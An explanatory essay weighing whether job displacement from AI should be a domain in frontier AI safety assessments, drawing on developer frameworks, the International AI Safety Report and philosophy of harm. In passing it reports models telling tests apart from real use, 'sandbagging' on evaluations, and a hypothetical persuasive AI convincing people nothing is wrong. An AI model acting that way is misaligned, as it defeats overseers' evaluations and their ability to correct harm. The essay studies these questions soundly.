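# Objections to treating economic disruption as an AI safety assessment domain

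## What it would mean to assess economic disruption as a safety risk

A safety assessment tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, and its results inform decisions on the model's development and release. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI assess their most advanced models for a short list of risk domains, which are classes of harm such as biological weapons or cyberattack. Since 2023, the larger developers have published policies that set out what they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous.

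Some researchers and legislators want AI safety assessments to cover the damage that AI may do to jobs. The legislators include the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who have sponsored a bill on the evaluation of advanced AI. Objections range from economists' points about who bears the cost of new technology to the worry that assessing more risks would crowd out testing for catastrophes. The strength of these objections depends on what covering jobs would involve, which could be anything from a chapter in a scientific report to a ban on releasing a model.

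### How a safety assessment works

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies that twelve developers had published by December 2025. The policies differ in wording and strictness, but most follow the same four steps, which are clearest in the case of biological weapons.

The assessment starts with a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI model to severe harm. For example, a person with some scientific training might want to make a known pathogen, lack the practical knowledge, and get that knowledge from a chatbot. The developer can then look for the ability this path depends on, which is helping a novice past the points where novices usually fail.

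The next step is to test the model's capabilities. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices. It also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which it must have specified safeguards in place. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could run the whole engineering process through laboratory equipment with no human involved.

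When a model crosses a threshold, the last step is to apply safeguards or delay the model. Safeguards are measures that lower its risk, such as refusal, monitoring, restricted access or security. OpenAI's policy is to hold back a "High" model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and to require safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development.

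These steps have affected releases. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The report adds that the tests have become harder to trust because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

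None of the twelve policies has a domain for jobs. The most common domains are biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Tests in the third domain already measure whether a machine can do a skilled person's work, but developers run them because automated research could speed up AI development beyond their ability to manage it, not because researchers could lose their jobs. Cohere's and NVIDIA's policies go beyond catastrophic risks and cover unlawful discrimination. Such policies can therefore include a social harm, though so far it has been one that the law already forbids.

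### Automation, displacement and economic disruption

"Damage to jobs" can mean labour automation, displacement or economic disruption. Labour automation means that machines perform tasks people were paid to do. It can occur without displacement, which means that workers lose jobs, hours or earnings because a machine has taken over their tasks. Displacement can in turn occur without economic disruption, which means displacement together with its wider effects on wages, demand, tax revenue and inequality, at a scale that strains institutions.

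Suppose an agency employs ten copywriters, who together write 1,000 product descriptions a month. The agency buys a language model that produces first drafts, so the copywriters now only edit, and each description takes half as long. This is already labour automation, whatever happens to the jobs. The labour the agency needs equals the number of descriptions ordered multiplied by the time each one takes. If orders stay at 1,000 a month, five people can do the work, and the other five may lose their jobs. But if the agency cuts its prices and orders rise to 2,000, it still needs all ten copywriters, and at 2,500 it has to hire. So jobs disappear only where demand grows by less than productivity.

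Even if all ten keep their jobs, there may be displacement, because the term also covers earnings. Editing a draft may take less skill than writing one, and the agency may find people who will do it for less pay. Research that Bengio and colleagues review finds that wages tend to fall and employment tends to grow in an occupation when machines take over its more expert tasks, while automating novice tasks tends to have the opposite effect.

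The experience of real writers fits the definitions fairly well. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) cites a study which found that, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of writing jobs on one online labour market had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings on it by 5.2%. That is modest displacement, not economic disruption. National studies from Denmark and the United States, which the 2026 edition reviews, found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Firms also report automation more often than displacement. In one survey of firms that use AI, 27% said it had replaced tasks their workers used to do, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases.

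A capability test can measure the first of these three things with some confidence. For example, it can show that a model writes acceptable product descriptions, but not how many more descriptions customers will order.

### Listing, reporting and gating

People who want jobs "included" in safety work may mean any of three arrangements, which differ greatly in what they require of a developer.

Listing means naming a risk in a taxonomy. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, has a section on labour markets in its chapter on risks, alongside sections on cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. Listing a risk creates no obligations, though it may influence research and funding.

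Reporting means measuring a risk and publishing the result. A developer might test each new model on tasks from real occupations and publish the scores before release, then publish data on how customers use the model at work. Bengio and colleagues discuss both kinds of evidence. They think work-task benchmarks can indicate which occupations a model is most likely to affect, but warn that these benchmarks may not reliably predict changes in employment or wages.

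Gating means making a model's release depend on its risk. OpenAI does this for biological weapons by withholding any model above the risk threshold until the safeguards are good enough. An equivalent rule for jobs could, for example, bar the sale of a model able to do most of a customer-support agent's work until a stated protection is in place. None of the twelve policies contains such a rule, and anyone drafting one would have to decide what the protection could be.

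Of the four steps, listing requires little more than a rough threat model. Reporting also requires the test, and only gating requires a threshold and a safeguard too. An objection that defeats a gating rule may therefore not apply to a reporting rule.

### The case for inclusion

The case begins with what losing a job does to people. Workers who lose their jobs involuntarily suffer a sharp fall in earnings and often never make it up. In the studies that Bengio reviews, wages after re-employment stay 5% to 30% lower for as long as 20 years. The risk of death rises by 50% to 100% in the first year after the job ends and by 10% to 15% annually over the next 20. Depression and suicide are more common, and the workers' children do worse at school. Harm of this kind, spread over a large part of the workforce, would be grave by any ordinary standard, and about 60% of jobs in advanced economies contain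 tasks that current AI could perform or assist with. (The figure includes the workers whom AI would make more productive, so it is no forecast of job losses.)

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) makes the fullest argument that economic disruption belongs to AI safety. It argues that researchers in the field concentrate on misuse and threats to human existence, while the greatest immediate risk may be the systematic loss of agency and economic dignity at work.

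Hazra and colleagues describe six risks. The first concerns "technical debt", the problems that build up when developers rush out poorly tested products and put off dealing with the consequences. They extend the idea to households. Standard theories of saving assume that people can roughly foresee their lifetime earnings, so they save in good years and draw on those savings in lean ones. If AI makes careers unpredictable, people can no longer plan this way, so they hoard what they can and spend according to their current income.

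The second risk is that automation outpaces workers' ability to adapt, which benefits the highly skilled and harms everyone else. The third is that the gains become concentrated among the owners of AI firms, which weakens workers' bargaining power. The fourth is that poorer countries may come to depend on AI that others own and control. The last two risks are less closely related to displacement as defined above. One is damage to learning, as when students rely on a chatbot in practice sessions and then do worse without it. The other is the use of copyrighted work to train models that then compete with the people who made it.

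As evidence that the effects have begun, they cite a study by Demirci and co-workers, who found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image-creation jobs fell by 17% after image generators did. The 21% fall is about ten times the 2% fall in writing jobs given earlier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger one covers programming as well as writing and compares these jobs with manual work. Still, a gap that wide is a reason to treat any single estimate from freelance platforms with care.

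The resulting recommendations are surprisingly mild towards developers. Hazra and colleagues see some logic in slowing AI down, but reject it as a remedy because development would move elsewhere and because such efforts tend to get mixed up with geopolitical rivalry. They ask governments for better unemployment insurance, wider safety nets and retraining. They also want more competition and openness in AI development, reliable detection of AI-written text, compulsory watermarks on AI output, disclosure of training data with royalties for its creators, and a role for workers in making policy. They ask AI researchers only in passing to consider safeguards when building systems that automate work. None of the six recommendations includes a threshold or a requirement that a developer hold a model back. The paper supports listing economic disruption as a safety risk and shifting research effort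 towards it, but an argument for gating models on that risk would need further premises.

Hazra and colleagues also answer the view that safety work should deal only with catastrophes. They borrow the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a takeover by a rogue AI, and accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it collapses. On this view, falling shared prosperity could increase polarisation and instability, and so lead more slowly to catastrophe. They add that people judge remote catastrophes badly, so those judgements should not determine the whole safety agenda. The first reply is more important, and it rests on a causal chain that they support mainly by analogy with the Industrial Revolution. The analogy supports their case only partly, because past waves of automation caused severe hardship for the workers they displaced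 but were followed in the longer run by strong growth in real wages for many workers.

Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that humans intend, make another form of the argument. They regard a fall in labour participation, roughly the share of working-age people who have or seek a job, as an alignment risk in its own right. They argue that advanced AI will probably put many people out of work for years, even if new jobs eventually appear. In their view, long mass unemployment drains public budgets, destabilises politics and concentrates power in a few firms. A government weakened in this way would respond badly to a dangerous AI system and have less money for the research that might prevent one.

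This gives even someone who cares only about catastrophe a reason to watch employment, because unemployment would make the other risks worse. The argument usually comes with a comparison of expected deaths. An even chance that mass unemployment kills 50 million people means 25 million expected deaths, and so does a one-in-200 chance that an AI catastrophe kills five billion. The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are guesses. There is good evidence that losing a job shortens lives, but much less for the weakest step in the argument, that AI will cause unemployment on that scale.

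Hazra and colleagues also take from Kulveit and co-workers the argument that ordinary people influence their societies partly because those societies need their work. If firms and states could do without that work, people would lose that influence, and their votes and purchases might count for less as well.

The *International AI Safety Report* gives the case some scientific standing. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy", and distinguish them from risks that the capabilities of individual models pose directly. The first edition listed six systemic risks: labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The second edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped several of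 these topics, but it kept labour markets, with human autonomy as the only other systemic risk. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so a systemic risk in the Report is not automatically one in European law.

On the evidence up to late 2025, Bengio and colleagues find that AI has had no effect on total employment, but several studies show falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. Much of economists' disagreement about what comes next is over whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people can. Bengio and colleagues mention possible technical measures, including pacing deployment so that workers have time to adapt and favouring AI that creates new tasks for people.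 They concede that it is often hard to tell in advance whether a system will displace workers or help them.

The Report also cautions that including a risk in its chapter on risks does not necessarily mean the risk is likely, is severe, or calls for policy action. An advocate can therefore cite the Report to show that serious scientists think the subject worth studying, but not to claim that they have found displacement comparable to biological weapons or that they want developers to gate on it.

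The case seems strongest for reporting. Employment statistics show a change only after it has happened, and much of what developers know about their own models and users never becomes public. If developers published what a new model can do at work and how customers then use it, governments would have some months to prepare, and no one would first have to agree on how many jobs will be lost.

There are seven objections to assessing economic disruption as a safety risk. Job displacement does not meet the criteria developers use to choose which risks to test for, such as those OpenAI publishes. Losing work to a machine is not the kind of harm that safety rules exist to prevent. Displacement moves income from some people to others without making society as a whole poorer. What happens to jobs depends on employers, markets and governments, so the risk does not lie in the model that the developer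 tests. No safeguard can stop a model from displacing workers without also removing the capabilities customers pay for. Assessing effects on jobs would take time and attention away from testing for catastrophic risks. Because the domain is so close to everyday politics, interest groups, politicians or the regulated firms could turn safety testing to their own advantage.

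## How developers choose which risks to test for

OpenAI routinely tests its models for a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy that contains the High and Critical thresholds, applies these five criteria to three areas of capability, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement.

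The simplest objection to assessing economic disruption is that it does not belong on this list. The objection's premises are that a developer should make release depend only on risks that meet criteria like OpenAI's, and that economic disruption does not meet them.

There is a reasonable case for using such criteria, because together they identify the risks for which withholding a model does some good. If no plausible path leads to harm, there is nothing to prevent, and a small harm may not justify withholding the model. Without a test, a developer cannot tell which models to withhold. If people can already cause the same harm with older tools, withholding the model changes little. If society can repair the harm once it appears, a developer can release the model and let others respond, instead of giving up its benefits to prevent a harm that may never occur.

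Developers may choose not to track a risk even if it is very grave. OpenAI, for example, removed nuclear weapons from its list of tracked risks in its 2025 revision. It explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so no one can fully study the subject in the open, and that would-be builders still face physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material.

### Applying the criteria to jobs

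OpenAI considers a risk plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to severe harm. Economic disruption meets this criterion because, if demand grows more slowly than productivity in many occupations at once, firms employ fewer people, and consumer spending and tax revenue fall. The national studies available by late 2025 had found no such effect on overall employment, but the criterion requires only a pathway. OpenAI accepts that it may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

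Measurability is a harder criterion for economic disruption to meet. OpenAI wants tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A developer can test whether a model writes good product descriptions, but the same score could accompany either job losses or new hiring at a copywriting agency, depending on how many descriptions customers order.

An advocate of inclusion can fairly reply that tests for biological weapons do not predict attacks either, since they show only that a novice could succeed with the model's help. But more help for novices never reduces the number of people able to make a pathogen, whereas a more capable model may either raise or lower employment in an occupation. Scores on work tasks are therefore a poor guide to displacement. On present methods, economic disruption fails this criterion, though better data on how customers use models could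 change that.

Whether economic disruption is net new depends on how one describes the outcome. OpenAI asks whether people could already have brought about the outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and cost. Mass unemployment is not new, since machines have displaced workers for centuries and recessions put millions of people out of work without AI. But if firms replaced most of their customer-support staff within a year for a small fraction of the wages, that would be new, because no one could have done it with the tools of 2021.

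The same choice of description arises in cybersecurity. Criminals broke into computers long before chatbots existed, but OpenAI tracks the risk because AI could remove the bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks. If greater scale can make cyberattacks a net new risk, it can also make job displacement one, provided that AI displaces workers much faster or more widely than earlier technology did. The evidence does not yet show that it will, so it is unclear whether displacement counts as net new.

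### Whether lost earnings are severe harm

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A small amount of job displacement could reach that sum. The American workforce is about 160 million people. If 2% of them, or 3.2 million, lost their jobs and a year's pay of roughly $65,000 each, they would lose about $208 billion in total.

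A full year without pay is a harsh assumption. If the 3.2 million workers found new jobs after six months, the loss would fall to $104 billion, which is probably below OpenAI's threshold. But many of them would earn less in their new jobs. Even a 5% cut, the smallest in the studies that Bengio reviewed, would cost each worker $3,250 a year, or $65,000 over the 20 years that such cuts can last. If all 3.2 million took that cut, they would lose a further $208 billion, before discounting future income. OpenAI does not specify a period within which the damage must occur, so the result depends partly on how many years one counts.

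The size of the damage depends even more on whether one counts gains as well as losses. When the agency dismisses five copywriters, it keeps their wages as profit or passes the saving to customers through lower prices. If one subtracts those gains, the damage shrinks, perhaps to nothing. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether economic damage means losses alone or losses minus gains.

There is a case for counting only losses. Few people would subtract a thief's gains from the damage done by a cyberattack, and OpenAI tracks biological capabilities as a danger even though it acknowledges that they can lead to cures. But this method would also count the billions of dollars in sales a company may lose when a rival brings out a better drug, and few people would want a safety policy to treat that as severe harm. Anyone who wants to count workers' lost earnings has to explain how they differ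 from those lost sales. One answer is that workers suffer hardship that shareholders mostly do not. Another is that part of the loss benefits no one, for example when people who want to work spend months producing nothing.

Deaths are easier to count because an employer's savings do not offset them. If 3 in every 1,000 of the displaced workers would have died in a given year anyway, that is 9,600 deaths. If losing a job raises that risk by 50% to 100% in the first year, as Bengio reports, displacement would cause 4,800 to 9,600 additional deaths that year, which meets OpenAI's standard of thousands of deaths.

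This estimate is also only illustrative, because it assumes that findings about past job losses hold for AI and that governments do no more for these workers than they did for earlier ones. It also implies that a recession that put the same number of people out of work would do as much harm, which is awkward for advocates because recessions are not a matter for AI developers. Still, the case that economic disruption could be severe looks stronger when it is based on deaths rather than dollars. At a large enough scale, economic disruption meets this criterion.

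### Whether anyone could repair the harm afterwards

OpenAI's remaining criterion is that the severe harm would be immediate once the outcome occurred, or inevitable because no feasible remedy existed. Economic disruption has more trouble meeting this criterion than the others. Firms usually take months or years to reorganise their work around a new tool, and governments can respond in the meantime with unemployment benefits, retraining or tax cuts for low earners. A new pathogen that spreads easily from person to person could leave governments without the time or means to respond.

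The harm to an individual worker may well be impossible to remedy. Someone who earns less for 20 years has a loss that existing benefits did not cover, and a death cannot be undone. But the criterion is whether feasible measures exist, and a government that pays too little in benefits could pay more. Paying too little is a political failure, and withholding a model is ill suited to correcting it.

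Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, is the best-known critic of this criterion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he traces it to Meta, whose own framework OpenAI credits as an influence on all five criteria. He had already criticized it when Meta proposed it. He reports that OpenAI's o3 model, when he asked, answered that the requirement looked engineered rather than principled, but he considers that partly unfair. He concedes that if people can respond to a harm after it starts and cope with it, that is a good reason to leave that harm out.

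His main objection is that some harms stop people from fixing them. An extremely persuasive AI could convince people, including those who would otherwise step in, that nothing was wrong, so a harm that was reversible in theory would continue. He also argues that a preparedness policy should track risks long before they become serious, because a developer that waits until a risk is clearly irreversible will act too late.

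Displacement could also disable its own remedy. A government that relies on taxing wages would have less money for benefits just as more people needed them. Following Kulveit, Hazra and colleagues also fear that people whose work nobody needs will lose political influence, which would make it harder for them to get help. But this mechanism is much weaker than the one Mowshowitz describes. People know when they have lost their jobs, and they can vote for someone who promises to help. AI would have to take over a large share of all paid work, far more than the 2% in the example above, before they lost that power. The criterion therefore excludes displacement on the scale seen so far, but whether it excludes the extreme case remains open.

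OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. They include nuclear weapons and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI has committed to developing threat models for these areas, improving the tests and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. If a category matures, OpenAI may move it to the tracked list. Some Research Categories already affect how OpenAI treats a model, but mainly because those capabilities could undermine the tests or safeguards for other risks, a reason that would not apply to job disruption.

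OpenAI's five criteria don't rule out a research category for economic disruption, which would amount to reporting. The objection based on those criteria therefore applies to gating, but not to listing or reporting.

Even against gating, the objection is only as strong as the criteria, which OpenAI wrote for its own use and can revise whenever it likes. An advocate of assessing economic disruption might reasonably say that a harm that kills thousands of people over several years deserves as much attention as one that kills them in a week. A defender of the criteria would reply that speed matters because it determines who can act. Elected governments have time to decide how to deal with a slow harm, and they have powers to tax and spend that a developer lacks.

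### Why OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion

OpenAI has already removed one social risk from its framework. The first version, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons and model autonomy. It set the Critical threshold for persuasion at content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and did not make persuasion a Research Category.

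The change did not let OpenAI release any model it would otherwise have had to withhold, though the timing might look suspicious. Under the first version, OpenAI could already release a model rated medium, and only a high or critical rating would have prevented release.

OpenAI gave two reasons. The first was that many of the challenges of persuasion need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". It cited its own work on technical standards for showing where online content came from, and its support for state legislation on the same subject. The second was that the framework covers only severe harm as OpenAI defines it, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. Mowshowitz could find only one candidate, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

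In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category and moved it to other parts of its safety work. These include the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework is meant to focus on catastrophic risks and is not the whole of the company's safety work.

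Much of this reasoning also applies to job displacement. Its remedies are even more clearly a matter for society, since they are largely insurance, taxation and education. Even Hazra and colleagues address most of their recommendations to governments.

However, the need for a response from society cannot be a sufficient reason to leave a risk out, because biological weapons also require one. OpenAI's guidelines include commitments to help improve public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model reaches the Critical level in biology, and to contribute to better cyberdefence policies if one reaches the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI still tests for both risks and makes release depend on the results. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about persuasion. He agrees that society has to respond to many forms of it, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility, because no society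 could cope with an AI that can talk almost anyone into anything.

OpenAI's reason, then, justifies excluding a risk only if the developer can add little to what society does. That is doubtful for persuasion, because OpenAI can bar political campaigns from using its products and still serve its other customers. It has no comparable group to exclude for jobs, because an agency that uses a model to write product descriptions is an ordinary customer using the product as intended. The argument from societal solutions is therefore stronger for jobs than for persuasion, at least for disruption on a scale that governments have handled before. If AI came to do nearly all paid work, it would be much less clear that governments could cope, and Mowshowitz's reply would have more force.

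OpenAI has since addressed persuasion again in a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws on advanced AI. It covers four systemic risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

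OpenAI treats harmful manipulation differently from the other three. It has not defined risk levels for it, describes its approach as exploratory, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing the model beforehand. Advocates of including jobs could cite this arrangement because it shows that a developer can take on a social risk without first setting a threshold for it, and can study that risk after release. The same approach to jobs would mean publishing data on how customers use a model at work, without making release depend on the results.

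### What other frameworks cover

Like OpenAI, other developers leave jobs out. None of the twelve policies that METR compared, which include those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, has a domain for jobs. Persuasion was also rare. When OpenAI dropped it, Mowshowitz noted that including it had set the first version apart from other developers' frameworks. But the agreement between companies is weak evidence that the criteria are right, because developers borrow from one another. OpenAI took ideas from Meta for its criteria and modelled two of its internal reports on Anthropic's.

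Legal requirements have not so far changed this at OpenAI. It designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, among other rules. None of the framework's four risks concerns jobs, so OpenAI evidently did not think that either the law or the code obliged it to assess economic disruption.

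The framework's measure of harm would also be a poor fit for job displacement. It covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. That dollar threshold is far lower than the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework, but 3.2 million dismissals by thousands of employers over a year would not normally count as one incident, however large the total loss.

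China's official guidance has a wider scope. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, a standards body, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that it keeps the 2024 edition's structure of principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines, but refines the classification of risks and adds principles for grading them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the new version covers employment and other social impacts, catastrophic risks, and the risks of open-source models in more depth.

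Chinese policymakers evidently see no contradiction in covering jobs and catastrophes in the same safety document. This counts against the idea that "safety" by its nature cannot cover employment. It is weaker evidence about gating, because policymakers can include a risk in guidance without making a model's release depend on it.

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a taxonomy of AI risks for India, takes the opposite position, though not consistently. It comes from researchers at Ashoka University and partner organisations, not from the Indian government. It defines an AI safety risk as a hazard that arises from a flaw in a system's design and causes the system to depart from its intended function. To help non-specialists apply the definition, it proposes asking, as a simple test, whether a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce the risk.

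A lending model that discriminates by caste is a safety risk on this test, because its developer could train a new version on more representative data. Malicious deepfakes also count, since Aggarwal and colleagues regard the lack of guardrails against them as a design fault. The deliberate use of an autonomous weapon in war does not count, because the weapon is doing what its designers intended. Aggarwal and colleagues class labour market disruption separately, as a systemic risk, together with cognitive decline and digital addiction. They consider these systemic risks ill-defined and think technical changes alone cannot address them, but still rank them among the most existential threats that AI poses.

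This gives a clearer reason for excluding jobs than any of OpenAI's criteria. A model that displaces copywriters usually does so because it works well, so there is no fault for the next version to correct. The proposed test is looser than the definition, though. A developer could conceivably reduce displacement at the agency by releasing a new version that refuses to write product descriptions. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore have to rely on the idea of a design flaw to exclude jobs, because asking only whether a new version could help would not exclude them.

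In practice, Aggarwal and colleagues do not exclude harms to jobs. They say they built their taxonomy from cases they had classified as AI safety risks, yet it has an entry for inequality and unemployment, which gives the example of AI tools threatening repetitive jobs in India's IT industry. Another entry, on the devaluation of human effort, cites artists in Bengaluru who report fewer projects and lower fees. Both entries belong to a broader class of risks that they think often call for governance and regulation. The inconsistency suggests that even people with a principled reason for excluding harms to jobs find it hard to leave them off a list of risks. It does not weaken Aggarwal and colleagues' reason for thinking that a developer cannot fix the problem by improving the model.

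In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework again, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a model called Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to extend the framework so that monitoring, alignment and security measures apply throughout training as well as at release. The existing thresholds remained in use in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

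Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run of a certain kind, and that it was working on a framework for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 2026, is organised around containing models during research, testing their alignment, and protecting against misuse once they are public. The revisions under way would make OpenAI assess its models earlier and more often, focusing on models that misbehave and people who misuse them.

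## Whether losing work to a machine is the kind of harm safety rules address

The next objection to assessing economic disruption is that losing a job to a machine is not the kind of harm safety rules exist to prevent. A copywriter can lose her job to a model that behaves exactly as its developer intended, at an agency that uses it lawfully.

According to this objection, safety rules address injury to people and damage to their property, and a worker who loses work to a machine is worse off but has suffered neither. If both claims are true, displacement is not a safety issue, however many people it affects.

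Much of ordinary safety practice does not treat losing work to a machine as a safety harm. A crane inspector checks whether the crane could fall on someone, not how many labourers it has replaced. If he failed a sound crane because it had replaced labourers, most people would think he had misunderstood his job.

People who lose their jobs are more likely to fall ill and die, which looks like injury. Anyone who argues that safety rules don't address job loss has to explain how this harm differs from an injury caused by a falling crane. The natural answer is that the worker lost in fair competition, so nobody wronged her.

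### Being harmed and being wronged

Something harms a person if it leaves her worse off in a way that matters to her life. Someone wrongs her by violating her rights. A robber does both, but one can harm people without wronging them.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic account of such cases in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that people owe it to society not to injure those interests of others that, by law or tacit understanding, "ought to be considered as rights". The fifth chapter applies this idea to competition. Anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss and wasted effort. Mill thought the losers had no legal or moral right to be spared this, and that society should step in only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

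The common law had reached much the same result centuries earlier. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had set up a school in the town and forced their fees down from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The court accepted that they had lost money but held that they had no claim. A loss from lawful competition still generally gives no right to sue.

Mill defended competition because he thought people in general were better off when everyone could compete freely, not because he thought the winners deserved their gains. His argument therefore justifies a kind of competition only as long as it serves the general interest.

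Suppose a baker opens a shop across the street from an established bakery and takes half its customers by selling better bread. The established bakery's owner may lose his savings. The new baker has harmed him without wronging him, and no one would call the new shop unsafe.

Suppose an insurance company installs software that does a clerk's work, and dismisses her. Unlike the baker, she has lost her job to a machine, and her own employer chose it. But an employer who honours her contract is as free to buy software as the baker's customers are to buy their bread elsewhere. If the company withholds redundancy pay it owes her, it wrongs her and she can sue it, but she would still have no complaint against the software's developer.

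Replacing a single clerk with software may wrong nobody, but that is harder to claim when software replaces 800,000 of a country's million clerks within two years. A defender of the objection could argue that each of these dismissals is just like the single clerk's, and that if none of them wrongs anyone, all of them together don't either.

However, scale changes what each worker loses. A clerk who loses her job can take her skills to another company, unless most companies have stopped employing clerks. In that case, she loses the value of her clerical skills as well as her job. Mill's reason for allowing such losses is also weaker when they are widespread. When losses are scattered and most people recover, nearly everyone may be better off with competition than without it. This is much less plausible for a large group that loses its livelihood all at once and gets no compensation.

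Mill himself did not extend his defence of competition, the best known of its kind, to automation that moved too fast. He wrote in *Principles of Political Economy* that if investment in machinery ever grew so quickly that it seriously cut into the funds that support workers, legislators would have a duty to slow it down. He doubted that this often happened, if it happened at all.

A more basic problem with using the distinction between harm and wrong as a guide to safety is that many safety rules apply where nobody has wronged anyone. Building codes protect people from earthquakes, and a regulator may refuse to license a medicine with dangerous side effects even if its maker is honest and patients are willing to take it. The clerks have no claim against the developer because it hasn't wronged them, but that isn't a reason for a safety assessor to ignore the harm to them.

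An assessor would care more about the kind of harm the clerks suffer. If losing a job were as deadly for them as for the 3.2 million workers in the earlier example, 1,200 to 2,400 more of the 800,000 would die in the first year. Each clerk's added risk of death would be at most 3 in 1,000, and nobody could tell afterwards which deaths the software had caused. But the same would be true of a slightly toxic food additive, which food safety regulators would certainly consider their responsibility.

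A defender could reply that the additive acts on the body, whereas the software affects the clerks only through the labour market. Economists use the term "pecuniary externality" for an effect on third parties that occurs only through prices or wages. Whether this puts the harm outside the scope of safety depends on how harm is defined, and current definitions lead to different conclusions.

### How standards and laws define harm

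The narrowest type of definition comes from engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is the two main international standards bodies' guidance for committees writing product standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. That definition does not include lost wages, so the objection is right about them.

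It is less clear whether damage to health from job loss counts as harm. The 1999 edition of Guide 51 limited injury to "physical injury", according to the entry *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms. The 2014 edition omits the word "physical" and notes that safety can also concern long-term effects on health. Depression after a dismissal is damage to health, and the definition does not exclude damage that occurs through the labour market.

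But reading the definition that literally would make any labour-saving product a hazard, such as a better dishwasher. Guide 51 was almost certainly not written with redundancy in mind. It deals with risks that arise from making, using and disposing of products, and it recommends safer designs, guards and protective devices, and information for users, which would do little for a clerk who has been made redundant.

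Even so, Guide 51 supports the objection less than it first appears to. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is "not tolerable", and what is tolerable depends partly on "the current values of society". Most societies have tolerated the ill health that follows ordinary job losses, but they might not if most clerks lost their work within two years. This definition can therefore explain why safety standards have left displacement out so far without showing that they always should.

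The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a much wider definition. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Health includes psychological harm, and property includes financial harm.

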